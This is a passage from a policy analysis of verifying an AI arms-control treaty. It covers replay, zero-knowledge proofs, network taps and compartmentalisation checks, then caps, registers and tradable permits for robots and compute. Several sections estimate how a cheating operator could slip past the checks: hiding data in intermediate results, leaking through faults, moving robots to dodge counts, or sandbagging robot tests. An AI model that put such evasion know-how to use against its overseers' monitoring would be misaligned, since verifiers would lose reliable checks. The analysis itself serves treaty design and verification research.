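Replay is also useful outside arms control, where customers want to check that a provider ran the model they paid for. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that runs each model on a single type of chip, so that a network of outside computers can recompute an answer exactly if someone challenges it. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider also commits to intermediate results between blocks of the model's layers. A customer can then recheck one block at one step without repeating the whole job.

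### Whose computers run the replay

If the verifier replays the computation on hardware it trusts, it can read the program and the model's parameters, so it knows exactly what it is checking. But the prover has to put those secrets into a rival's machine.

Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could limit leaks from that machine to about one kilobit per second, for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At that rate, a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters, or 8 × 10^12 bits, would take about 250 years to leak. Researchers have compressed models 16-fold with little loss of ability, which would cut the time to about 16 years. They think 100-fold compression is possible, which would cut it to about two and a half years.

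Many secrets are much smaller than a model. Ten pages describing a new training method come to about 240,000 bits and would leak in four minutes, and customers' messages are short too. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter isolation for the sealed room than for the rest of the data centre, and thinks even a few leaked bits could be serious there. A verifier's computer could also leak one bit at a time through deliberate faults, so the parties would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

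Algorithmic secrets are less of a concern in Plan A's default version, because companies would already be publishing their methods. They would still want to protect their parameters and their customers' privacy.

The prover could instead run the replay on its own hardware. The verifier would receive hashes of the inputs and outputs and compare them with the tap's. It could also learn the sizes of the inputs and outputs and how much computing the task took. This would leak very little information, but the verifier couldn't read the program to see what it does.

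| Method | What the verifier can check | What could leak | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on the verifier's hardware | Program, parameters, inputs and outputs | Methods, customers' data and, slowly, the model | Keeping a rival's computer sealed |
| Replay on the prover's hardware | That outputs follow from inputs, their sizes and the computing cost | Very little | Telling training from inference without the code |
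| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model produced the output | Usually the model's architecture | Computing cost and errors in the proof software |

### Telling whether a program trains a model

Even a verifier that can read the program may not be able to tell what it does. Under Rice's theorem, which dates from the early 1950s, no method can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

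A perfect test for whether a program trains a model would also reveal whether any given calculation eventually finishes. Someone could write a program that performs the calculation and then trains a model, so that it trains the model only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every calculation, so a perfect test for training cannot exist.

Real data centres have limited time and memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But a similar problem arises in practice, because an operator can disguise its code and the test would have to detect training methods that nobody has invented yet.

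An agreement can avoid the general problem by permitting only certain programs. It could require a fixed sequence of simple operations with no open-ended loops, so that a checker can follow every step. It could also have the checker reject anything it doesn't recognise, though this would cause some false alarms. Plan A would allow only approved inference code and approved parameters. The verifier would then only need to confirm that a program is on the approved list, though someone would have to examine each program carefully before adding it.

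The methods above work only if the verifier can see the code. Reuter and colleagues' *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require this. The prover commits to a frozen copy of its model and inference code, and every later output must be reproducible from that copy with a small amount of computing and extra input. A data centre is *compartmentalised* if its work divides into pieces that can each be reproduced this way.

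Inference divides easily, because each answer depends on the frozen model and its own prompt. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 MB. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens requires all trillion, a million times as much input, and roughly a million times as much computing. If an operator declared each training step as a separate piece, the step would still depend on the changes that earlier steps made, which aren't in the frozen copy. For a very large model, the parameters and the other numbers that training carries from step to step take up 10–20 TB, at least 5 million times the size of that 2 MB prompt.

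Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even if it used an algorithm designed to evade them. Outside researchers find the idea promising, but it is too new to have been tested much. The checks would not catch every contribution to training, because an operator could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning on the monitored chips and update the model elsewhere.

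### Proofs that hide the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The prover shows that it knows some secret numbers *w* for which a public calculation *C*, applied to an input *x*, gives the output *y*:

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

For an AI model, *x* could be the contract, *y* the summary and *w* the parameters. If the prover has committed to a hash of *w*, the verifier learns that this model produced the summary, without seeing the parameters. Most existing systems still require the prover to publish the model's architecture, such as its number of layers.

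Researchers usually add that the method takes too much computation. In experiments on tiny models in 2026, proving that a model had produced one token took over a million times as long as producing it. In a larger test, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The same chip should need less than half a second for the pass itself, so proving it takes a few thousand times as long. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, though, because zkLLM proves a whole-number approximation of the model, while the small experiments proved the chip's exact arithmetic.

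The verifier needs proofs of only a random sample of tokens, so the method may be practical even if proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it. If the operator sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it can prove one token in a billion. A cheating operator could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before being caught. The experimenter first estimated that this would let a few gigabytes of hidden data leave the building. One of Plan A's contributors agreed that the plan had overlooked sampling and assumed that the prover would need to prove every token.

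The contributor then asked specialists, who raised another problem. Each token depends on all the text before it, so a proof of one token would have to cover every earlier token too. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the proof would take about 10,000 times as much work. The experimenter replied that the prover could commit to the model's stored intermediate results (the KV cache) after each token and then prove one step at a time.

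Working through this reply showed that the first estimate left out the data a false step could hide in the new intermediate results, in addition to the token. These results take up about 30 kB per step in one large model, so a billion false steps could hide some 30 TB. A similar amount could be hidden under the more expensive design. It would allow checks of only one token in 10 trillion, and 10 trillion false tokens at two bytes each contain 20 TB.

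That is enough to send 20 to 30 complete gradients for a trillion-parameter model, far too few for ordinary training. It is also enough for 2,000 to 3,000 LoRA updates, each a hundredth the size of a complete gradient, which a cheat might find useful. A prover could reduce the leak by devoting more computation to proofs or by making each proof require less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) claims proofs in milliseconds instead of minutes. It relies on the observation that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal calculations, and one of its protocols assumes that at least one of two servers is honest. Neither assumption is safe against a government that controls both servers and can design a model to deceive the check.

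Errors in the proof software are another risk. If a programmer leaves out one of the conditions that a valid calculation must satisfy, a prover can "prove" something false without anyone noticing. Researchers have found many such errors in existing systems.

The disagreement is wider for training. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the computation required about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the overhead could be 2–10%. In their design, the developer commits to its data, starting parameters and architecture before the run. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results while taps record the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks a step, and the developer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the hashes.

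For a $100 million run, they estimate that training would cost an extra $2–10 million, mostly for making it reproducible. This estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs, whereas Baker and colleagues' figure is for proving the computation itself, so part of the gap comes from counting different things. Random checks still bring a real saving. The design covers only pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, or models such as DeepSeek's that use only some of their parameters at a time.

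### What exists so far

Network taps are the most mature part. Stock exchanges use similar devices to record trades, and mid-range programmable chips can calculate hashes at the speed of modern data-centre links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two organisations, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo Design in 2026, have prototyped taps for AI verification. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps where cables leave the building would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the much faster links inside would add 0.2–1.5%, or $20–150 million, and would probably have to record random samples. Copper links would need new equipment that is at least a year from production.

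Engineers have also built a switch that removes hidden messages from the timing and headers of network traffic. It is a poor choice for a treaty because it can be reprogrammed, and nobody has built a version with fixed circuits. Replay and proofs of inference work in the laboratory on models much smaller than frontier models. The complete system, with taps that neither side has to trust and a sealed room where the two sides' computers check each other, is still a design. Cankaya wants parts that suppliers can deliver within weeks or months, but does not forecast that this will be possible.

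Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept for their training proofs in about 36 months (mid-2029), and list thirteen problems that researchers have to solve first. They think custom chips for verification would take six to ten years. Plan A's scenario needs verification sooner than that, because the scenario starts to diverge from the race before 2030.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a stricter standard for a system that only has to restrict chips to inference. It requires at least one of three things: proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computing, memory wipes every few minutes, or replay accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of the output's capacity for hidden messages. Its author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of them. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that determined states will be able to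 get around both chip features and external devices until there is substantial progress. They consider the layers that rely on people the most readily available now.

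## Capping the number of robots

Chip inspections would show how much computing a country can do but would reveal little about how fast its factories are growing. People still do most physical work, and a country's workforce grows by a few percent a year at most. If AI learns to control robots as well as people control their own hands, robots could do most of the work of building more robots. Industrial output, including weapons, could then grow as fast as the robots multiply. A cap on the number of robots would slow this growth.

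A cap would start from a small base. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reported that factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.66 million in service. Steel for Fuel's *The robots are coming* gives a similar total, roughly five million, and an average price of less than $20,000 an arm. China had over 2 million robots in its factories and accounted for 54% of global demand in 2024, according to BISI's *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*. Humanoid robots are a tiny share of these totals. The American company Figure had shipped about 150 of them when investors valued it at $39 billion, according to Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026).

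### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through phones whose cameras watch their work. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, through better workers, better-run firms and office staff who move into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and a network of automated factories makes all the parts for more factories. The third stage relies on microscopic machines. A robot cap would not restrain the first stage, because it needs hardly any new robots.

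The world's last doubling of robots took six years. Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run the machines, a doubling might take about a year. It prefers a calculation based on existing factories. If physical capital worth *K* adds value *V* each year, it takes about

*T* = *K* / *V*

years to produce its own worth again. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake), which gives 2.1 years. The ratio leaves out the cost of labour, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that. It also thinks AI management could shorten the time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate down to a year or less.

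The second calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But that price applies only if the factory already exists. Doubling the number of robots means building new factories, and a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to do so in one. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then halves it because AI would replace costly engineers and managers.

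Both calculations assume that everything a factory or robot produces could become new machinery. But American manufacturers also make food and medicine, and machines wear out. If half of the value added went into new capital and a tenth of the old capital wore out each year, total capital would grow by 14% a year and take more than five years to double. It would double in 1.1 years if all the value added went into new capital and AI doubled output, or if half did and AI quadrupled output. The one-year estimate therefore depends on a country reinvesting at least half of the value its factories add, and on a guess about how much AI management would raise their output.

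Other objections concern what robots can't supply. *Tech I'm skeptical of and why* argues that robots don't eliminate labour costs, because they require raw materials, equipment and loans. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, expects economists to object that power grids, factories and housing change more slowly than software. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks AI's ability to keep expanding with no people left to help it is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. They discuss the shortcomings of current humanoids and the importance of tacit knowledge, which workers pick up on the job and may never write down.

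Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots, but based on studies of other industries, it expects their number to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that three months each. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, compared with 38 times at a constant rate, and the next doubling would take about six weeks. Forethought notes that rats can double their numbers that fast in good conditions, and estimates that the shortest doubling time eventually possible for robots is days or weeks.

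### When one country grows faster

The case for a joint cap is strongest if two rivals grow at different rates. In Astral Codex Ten's example of 150% growth a year in America and 100% in China, output is multiplied by 2.5 and by 2, so the ratio between them rises by a quarter each year. If they start equal, the ratio is nearly 2 after three years, 3 after five and

1.25^10 ≈ 9.3

after ten. At these rates one economy doubles every nine months and the other every twelve, so a three-month difference is enough. Neither country has to cheat. The slower one would see the gap opening within a few years, while it was still strong enough to break the agreement or start a war.

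The country with the fastest industrial growth may not be the one with the best AI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build advanced AI but win the industrial race that follows. They also ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

Output does not translate directly into military strength, but robots could make the conversion faster. RAND warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. It is most concerned about advanced AI in robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run their own software on board. In most settings it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks, and it finds that nearly all broad restrictions, if not all, would harm a country's competitiveness. A treaty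 would reduce that harm, since competitors would accept the same restrictions.

### Zones and ceilings in Plan A

A special economic zone is an area with different business rules from the rest of the country. Shenzhen became one of China's first in 1980. Under Plan A, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to such zones and monitor them much as they monitor data centres. They do this partly to stop anyone from using advanced medical technology to make biological weapons, and partly to keep growth even. Inspectors can also check which robots, parts and materials cross a zone's boundary.

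That works better for factories than for services. A robot that nurses the sick or repairs roofs has to leave the zone to do its job, so inspectors would need to track it elsewhere.

In Plan A, governments agree to let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100e. Daniel Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this restriction is not one of the plan's core principles. In the scenario, governments adopt it because they fear that faster growth would be destabilising, and they distribute the revenue from the permits to citizens.

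The robot cap is very loose by current standards. Eighty million is about 17 times the number of industrial robots in the world in 2024, when the United States had roughly 400,000. If the American total quadrupled each year to reach 80 million in 2032, it would be 1.25 million in 2029, 5 million in 2030 and 20 million in 2031. Quadrupling every year means doubling every six months, which is twice as fast as Forethought's estimate for robots that build robots. At Forethought's rate, the cap would not limit anyone at first.

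Existing industry might grow faster than that for a while. Carmakers produce around 90 million vehicles a year, and a humanoid contains far less material than a car. If carmakers converted their plants, human workers could build tens of millions of robots before robots had to build more robots. The cap could then bind early, as it does in the scenario.

Electricity might limit compute before the cap did. At the 1.5 kW per chip estimated for Colossus, 5 billion H100s would draw 7,500 GW, about twice the world's average electricity generation. Chips that did ten times as much arithmetic per watt would still need 750 GW for the same compute, roughly one and a half times what the United States uses.

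### Stock, production and one doubling a year

It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the caps limit the total number of robots or the number made each year. "Production" suggests yearly output, and a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement also mentions limits on "robot production". But "a cap of 80M robots" sounds like a total. The most natural reading is that governments limit how many robots companies may add each year, and that 80 million is the resulting ceiling on the number in use.

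The two readings differ less than one might expect. If production has quadrupled every year for a long time, the total ever built is

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3

times the latest year's production. If 80 million is the total, factories made about 60 million of them in the last year, and if it is one year's production, the total is about 107 million. Both quantities quadruple each year. The choice matters more for scrapped robots, because an owner who replaces one uses up part of a production limit but leaves the total unchanged.

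Kokotajlo also seems to give a lower cap, saying that governments "effectively limit growth to about one doubling a year". But he says that the artificial workforce might double once or twice a year, and that it would have little effect on the whole economy while it was small. The limit of one doubling a year therefore most likely refers to the economy, and the quadrupling to robots and chips.

If robots and AI are allowed to quadruple each year, the economy can stay within a limit of one doubling a year only for a short time. Suppose they produce a third of all output, and their output quadruples in a year while the rest of the economy stands still. Total output then doubles. Robots and AI now produce two-thirds of it, so another quadrupling would triple the total. To keep the economy to one doubling a year, governments would soon have to tighten the cap.

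The compute figures in Davidson's "dry tinder" essay for Forethought fit this reading. Compute grows 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, or about 4.6-fold a year, and another 100-fold from then to 2040, or about 1.9-fold a year. According to the footnote in the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, which averages 70% a year, so one doubling a year is closer to a maximum than an average.

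### From the factory to the scrapyard

The IFR estimates the number of robots in service by adding up the robots that makers have delivered and assuming that each works for 12 years and then stops. That is good enough for market research, but enforcing a treaty would require knowing where each machine is.

Registration would start at the factory, where inspectors could watch each finished robot receive a number. The record would list its model, its first owner and the serial numbers of its main parts. Inspectors could then keep the same kind of balance as for chips. But robots are easier than chips to take apart and rebuild, so a workshop could assemble an unregistered robot from spare motors and the arms of two scrapped ones. The number would therefore have to belong to a part that is hard to replace, such as the main controller, and the treaty would have to restrict sales of that part.

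A robot licence would let a named owner, who is responsible for the machine, operate a registered robot under stated conditions. These might include limits on where it operates and what work it does, approved software and a way to switch it off remotely. Tradable permits would be separate from licences and would keep the national total under the cap. A country could license robots for safety reasons without capping their number.

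Existing registers don't always count machines. The United States requires owners to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams, but one registration covers every drone a person flies for fun. The number of hobby registrations is therefore closer to the number of owners than the number of drones. A treaty capping robots would need a separate entry for each machine.

Inspectors in a zone could check a random sample of robots from the register, as they would with chips. But chips stay in their racks, while an operator could move one robot from site to site ahead of the inspectors and present it under several ID numbers. To prevent this, inspectors would have to visit sites at the same time or require robots to stay in place during the count. Each robot would also need an ID number that the operator couldn't swap.

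If one in twelve of 80 million robots wears out each year, owners would scrap about 6.7 million annually, more than all the industrial robots in the world in 2024. If 5% of scrapping reports are false, about 330,000 robots would leave the register each year but keep working. Inspectors could watch the registered controllers being destroyed, which would be less work than watching whole robots being shredded.

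### What counts as one robot

The IFR uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves along at least three axes and is either fixed in place or mounted on something mobile. This definition suits the machines that factories have bought for decades but is a poor fit for a treaty on AI-run industry.

| Machine | Industrial robot under the standard? | Problem if it counts as one |
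|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Yes | One may work a single shift and another all day and night |
| Humanoid | Yes, in industrial use | New software could move it from packing boxes to guarding a base |
| Self-driving lorry | No, it has no arm | It replaces a driver, but so might any car with the right software |
| Drone | No | A toy and a bomber would each use one permit |
| Automated factory line | Only its arms | Conveyors, presses and machine tools do much of the work |
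| Old robot with better software | Yes, already on the register | It does more work, but the total stays the same |

A cap that counts every machine equally would be hard to apply to drones. Ukraine alone made more than a million in 2024, many for a few hundred dollars each. In Plan A, a robot permit costs around $200,000 in 2032, so nobody would use one on a cheap drone. Exempting small drones from the cap would leave out one of the main weapons of recent wars, so a treaty would probably need a separate limit for them.

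An automated line causes the opposite problem, because a company could replace twenty robot arms with one large machine that does the same job, and use one permit or none. If regulators counted every motor or moving joint instead, they would have to include washing machines and lifts. A better rule might require a licence for any plant that can run without human workers, however many robots it contains.

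China's policy classes would not settle which robots a cap should count. The Made in China 2025 programme covers industrial, special-purpose and service robots, as Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission. Jamestown Foundation's *Embodied Intelligence* defines special-purpose robots as those for hazardous or military use. These classes depend on the robot's job, which an owner can change. A treaty that covered only industrial robots would miss machines that worry a rival more.

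Some new designs will be hard to classify under any definition of a robot the parties choose. One critic objects that the AI Futures Project's plan has no procedure for settling disagreements over what the agreement prohibits, short of destroying each other's compute. To keep a dispute over whether a driverless tractor is a robot from escalating that far, the parties would need a technical commission that could rule on new machines before they went into mass production.

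### Counting heads or working capacity

A cap on the number of robots encourages owners to get as much work as possible out of each one. Something similar happened when Japan agreed in 1981 to limit the number of cars it exported to the United States. Japanese carmakers shipped larger and better-equipped models, so the value of each car rose.

An alternative is to weight each robot by how much work it can do. If *n* robots of one kind work *h* times a person's hours at *s* times a person's speed, they are worth

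*W* = *n* × *h* × *s*

workers. A thousand arms that work one shift at human speed equal 1,000 workers. A thousand humanoids with the hours and productivity in Forethought's example equal 6,000. The American cap of 80 million could therefore stand for 80 million workers, about half the present American labour force, or 480 million, nearly three times as many.

Weighting reflects what the rivals fear more closely than a simple count does, but inspectors can't read *s* from a label because it depends on the task and the software, and software changes quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *Where does a robot think?*, most of the leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillions in large language models. At one byte per parameter, the largest of these would take less than 20 minutes to download over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. If an update doubled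 the speed of every robot, a country exactly at its weighted limit would have to switch half of them off, so owners would have a reason to hide improvements or make their robots perform badly in tests.

A treaty could keep the count of robots separate from the weights given to each model. Inspectors would register each robot by model and record features that software can't change, such as how much it can lift and how far it can reach. Each year a joint laboratory could test a few robots of each model with current software and update the weights. Chips can be recorded by model and converted to H100e afterwards in the same way, although engineers can measure a chip's arithmetic rate much more reliably than a robot's skill at a task such as plumbing.

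If robots depend on models in monitored data centres, inspectors can measure how much they use and operators can cut them off. But the bandwidth caps that restrict a data centre to inference leave little capacity for video from robots' cameras, which would push developers to run the models on the robots. If each of 80 million robots carried a tenth of an H100's computing power, they would hold 8 million H100e, sixteen times the covert project's stock in Plan A. They would be as bad at training as phones are, because they would be scattered and poorly connected, but the compute register would still have to include them.

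### Robots compared with chips

Many more companies make robots than AI chips, and China is much stronger in robots than in chips. Japan's FANUC, the largest maker of industrial robots, has over a million installed, according to Activant Capital. Chinese firms' share of their home market rose from 47% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, according to BISI. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* puts the share lower, at nearly 50%, and estimates that a common type of robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China.

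Washington therefore couldn't control the supply of robots as it has tried to control the supply of advanced chips. SemiAnalysis says that the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, already contains no American components. MERICS's *Embodied AI* finds that China's humanoid sector as a whole still depends on Nvidia's chips and software but is rapidly replacing foreign hardware. The G1 may be ahead of the rest of the sector.

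Most robot parts also have other uses. Electric cars need motors, batteries and cameras, and MERICS counts China's lead in electric cars among the country's advantages in robotics. The closest thing to a bottleneck is the precision gear in a robot's joints, which a few Japanese firms have long dominated, though Chinese companies make them too. According to the Jamestown Foundation, China's robot plan for 2016–2020 identified reliance on foreign parts as a weakness, including servo motors, which move a joint to an exact position. Machine tools also use servo motors, so an inspector who counted the motors to estimate the number of robots would have to work out how many went into machine tools.

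If China and the United States could each multiply their current robot stocks by the same factor, China would keep a lead of about five to one. Equal limits per person would reduce that lead only to about four to one, because China has so many more people. Equal totals would favour the United States by removing the lead. In Plan A, the deal gives the United States some advantage in compute, and China could get an advantage in robots in return.

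Robots are also harder to see from outside. They don't need to work in one place, and a thousand humanoids that use half a kilowatt each draw only 0.5 MW, a hundredth of the power of the smallest data centre that the Federation of American Scientists' satellite method is meant for. An observer can see a large factory from above, but not whether people or robots work inside. Inspectors could learn more from deliveries of steel and electricity, or from the number of people arriving for each shift.

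A hidden stock of robots could grow, but a hidden stock of chips can't without a chip factory. If inspectors missed 1.5% of 80 million robots, those 1.2 million could become 19 million after four years of doubling annually. This growth would require mines, parts factories and power, which would be hard to conceal. The hidden robots' share of the total would shrink while legal robots quadrupled every year, but would hold steady once the cap limited legal robots to one doubling a year.

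Robots can be used directly in war, for example to carry rifles or repair tanks, whereas chips affect a war mainly through the software they run. Armed forces would therefore probably demand that machines on their bases be exempt from the cap, or at least from foreign inspection. A government with such an exemption could remove robots from the civilian count by relabelling them as military. A treaty could include military robots in the national total without disclosing their locations, and let inspectors count them as they left the factory. Inspectors would then know how many military robots a country had bought, but would have to rely on its own reports of how many it had lost or scrapped.

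## Trading permits for robots and compute

Under *cap-and-trade*, a government that limits the country to 80 million robots issues 80 million permits and lets companies buy and sell them, instead of choosing the owners itself. If a robot would earn $50,000 a year in a warehouse and $90,000 in a shipyard, the warehouse can sell its permit to the shipyard at a price that benefits both, and the total number of robots stays the same.

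### From the cap to the penalty

Once a government has fixed the total, it can auction the permits, as in Buteau's description of Plan A, or give them away. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, explain how carbon markets give out free permits. Under *grandfathering*, a company receives *A* = *γH* permits, where *H* is its past emissions and *γ* is below 1. Under *benchmarking*, it receives as many permits as an efficient company would need to produce the same current output.

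Grandfathering would work badly for robots, because companies that saw a cap coming would build as many as they could beforehand to raise *H*. Free permits of either kind would also give shareholders money that an auction would have raised for the public. A company could sell a free permit for $200,000, so it would charge its customers as though it had bought the permit. For 80 million permits, shareholders would gain $16 trillion. A treaty that also capped robots in the other main countries would weaken the usual argument for free permits, which is that they keep companies from moving abroad.

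Companies then trade permits, and a public register records who holds each one. In a carbon market, a company surrenders one permit for every tonne it has emitted, and the government cancels it. A robot works for years, so its permit would instead stay attached to its registration number. An owner could transfer a permit to *hold* a robot to that robot's replacement, but would use up a permit to *add* a robot when the new robot left the factory.

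Carbon markets usually let companies bank unused permits for later years. Banking permits to add robots would be dangerous in a treaty, because a country that left 20 million unused in each of three years could exceed its normal limit by 60 million in the fourth. Permits to hold robots avoid this problem if they expire each year, because permits left unused last year do not raise the total allowed this year.

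In the European Union's carbon market, companies without enough permits pay a penalty of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still have to surrender the missing permits. Suppose inspectors find a robot without a permit with probability *p*, and its owner must then pay a fine *F* and buy a permit at price *P*. Cheating costs more on average than buying a permit if *p*(*F* + *P*) is greater than *P*. With a permit price of $200,000 and a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $800,000, many times what the robot cost to make. Small firms might be unable to pay it, so regulators would also need the power to confiscate robots.

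### What a permit is worth

A company will pay for a permit up to the profit that the robot would bring. If the robot earns *E* a year for *T* years after running costs, costs *K* to make, and the interest rate is *r*, the permit is worth

*P* = *E*/(1 + *r*) + *E*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *E*/(1 + *r*)^*T* − *K*.

Plan A's permit price of about $200,000 would be consistent with a robot that costs $30,000 and earns $60,000 a year for five years. At 10% interest, those earnings are worth about $227,000 today, which leaves about $197,000 for the permit after subtracting the robot's cost. The least profitable robot that still gets a permit sets the price. Owners of more profitable robots pay the same price and keep the extra profit.

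Without a cap, companies would keep adding robots until competition pushed earnings down to about $7,900 a year, just enough to recover the $30,000. The cap keeps earnings at $60,000 by limiting the number of robots, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

One reviewer of Plan A thinks $200,000 is lower than its other assumptions imply. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Value of the permit |
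|---|---|
| None | $197,000 |
| Interest rate of 5% | $230,000 |
| Owner can reuse the permit forever | $521,000 |
| Robot earns $240,000 a year and costs $100,000 | $810,000 |
| Earnings halve every year | $68,000 |
| Interest rate of 80% | $41,000 |

Forethought estimates that a humanoid's yearly work would be worth $240,000 at present American wages. This is an upper estimate because it ignores running costs. With tens of millions of such machines at work, the price of manual labour would fall. Each robot's earnings would also fall over time if the cap rose fourfold every year, and permit buyers would allow for that in their bids.

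The table includes an 80% interest rate because American output in the scenario grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033. Investors with such opportunities would not accept a 10% return. At 80%, a robot would have to earn about $194,000 a year for its permit to be worth $200,000. The reviewer is probably right if permits are permanent or robots are as productive as Forethought supposes. But $200,000 looks believable for a permit that lasts only as long as one robot.

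A permit has no value if factories can't make as many robots as the cap allows. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production across all types doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision gears currently limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output, though Epoch AI expects that ceiling to rise. As long as gears are the bottleneck, the gear makers collect the profit from scarcity. In the example, a robot and its permit are worth $227,000 together. If a few suppliers could raise the price of the robot from $30,000 to $150,000, the permit would be worth only $77,000. American permit revenue would shrink, and the Japanese and Chinese companies that make the gears would gain.

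### A cap or a tax

If governments knew exactly what robots were worth to companies, a tax could limit the number of robots as precisely as a cap. In the example, companies would choose to own 80 million robots if they had to pay $200,000 for each one. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a tax or a cap is better when governments have to decide before they know.

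Suppose each additional million robots lowers the value of the next one by $1,000. After the government has set its policy, each robot turns out to be worth $40,000 more than it thought. Under a cap, the number of robots stays at 80 million and the permit price rises to $240,000. Under a tax, companies buy another 40 million robots, which brings the value of the next one back down to $200,000.

Whether the cap or the tax works better depends on how quickly harm to everyone else grows. If each additional million robots raises the harm from the next robot by $3,000, the best response is to add 40,000/(1,000 + 3,000), or 10 million robots. The cap allows 10 million too few, and the tax allows 30 million too many. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, it is nine times as large under the tax ($1.8 trillion against $200 billion). If the harm rises by only $250 per million, the best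 response is to add 32 million robots, and the loss is sixteen times as large under the cap.

Weitzman's general result for the advantage of a tax over a cap is

*Δ* = *σ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

Here *c* is how fast the value of another robot to its owner falls as the number of robots rises, *b* is how fast the harm from another robot grows, and *σ*² measures the uncertainty about that value. A tax is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and a cap is better when *b* is larger. Uncertainty about the harm alone does not affect the choice, because companies would not respond to it under either a tax or a cap.

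The ten-millionth robot probably does about as much harm through job losses as the nine-millionth, so *b* is small and a tax suits the problem. *Navigating the future of work* (Ahn, 2024) proposes taxing companies that deploy AI and robots capable of autonomous decisions. The tax would fund support for displaced workers and give companies a reason to keep people where automation is only slightly cheaper. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) instead proposes a tax on each use of a model, charged at the point of sale. Neither tax would guarantee a limit on the number of machines.

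The military balance is different because a rival might tolerate repeated additions of a million robots until it concluded that it was about to lose the ability to defend itself. Near that point, *b* is very large, which favours a cap.

Under a treaty, a cap is also easier to verify than a tax, an advantage outside Weitzman's model. Inspectors can check a cap by counting robots, but a government could undermine a tax by charging its companies $200,000 a robot and handing the money back as cheap loans or military contracts. The tax would be law but would have little effect on how many robots companies built. Each state could still use a tax at home to stay below its treaty limit.

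### Dividing the total between states

Trading within a country can correct a poor first allocation, since companies that need more permits can buy them. Trading between rival countries isn't safe, because a robot in China and a robot in the United States affect the balance of power in opposite ways. Carbon permits don't have this problem, since a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. If American companies sold 10 million robot permits to Chinese companies at $200,000 each, they would earn $2 trillion, and the gap between the two countries' robot numbers would shift by 20 million in China's favour. The sellers would keep the money, but the whole United States would be weaker relative to China.

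A treaty would therefore need to ban such sales or require both governments to approve them, and the opening shares would matter for as long as it lasted. Here is how 100 million permits would be divided under five simple rules, using approximate figures for 2024 and 2025:

| Rule | China (millions) | United States (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current industrial robots (equal growth) | 83 | 17 |
| Population | 80 | 20 |
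| GDP, adjusted for local prices | 57 | 43 |
| Equal totals | 50 | 50 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 39 | 61 |

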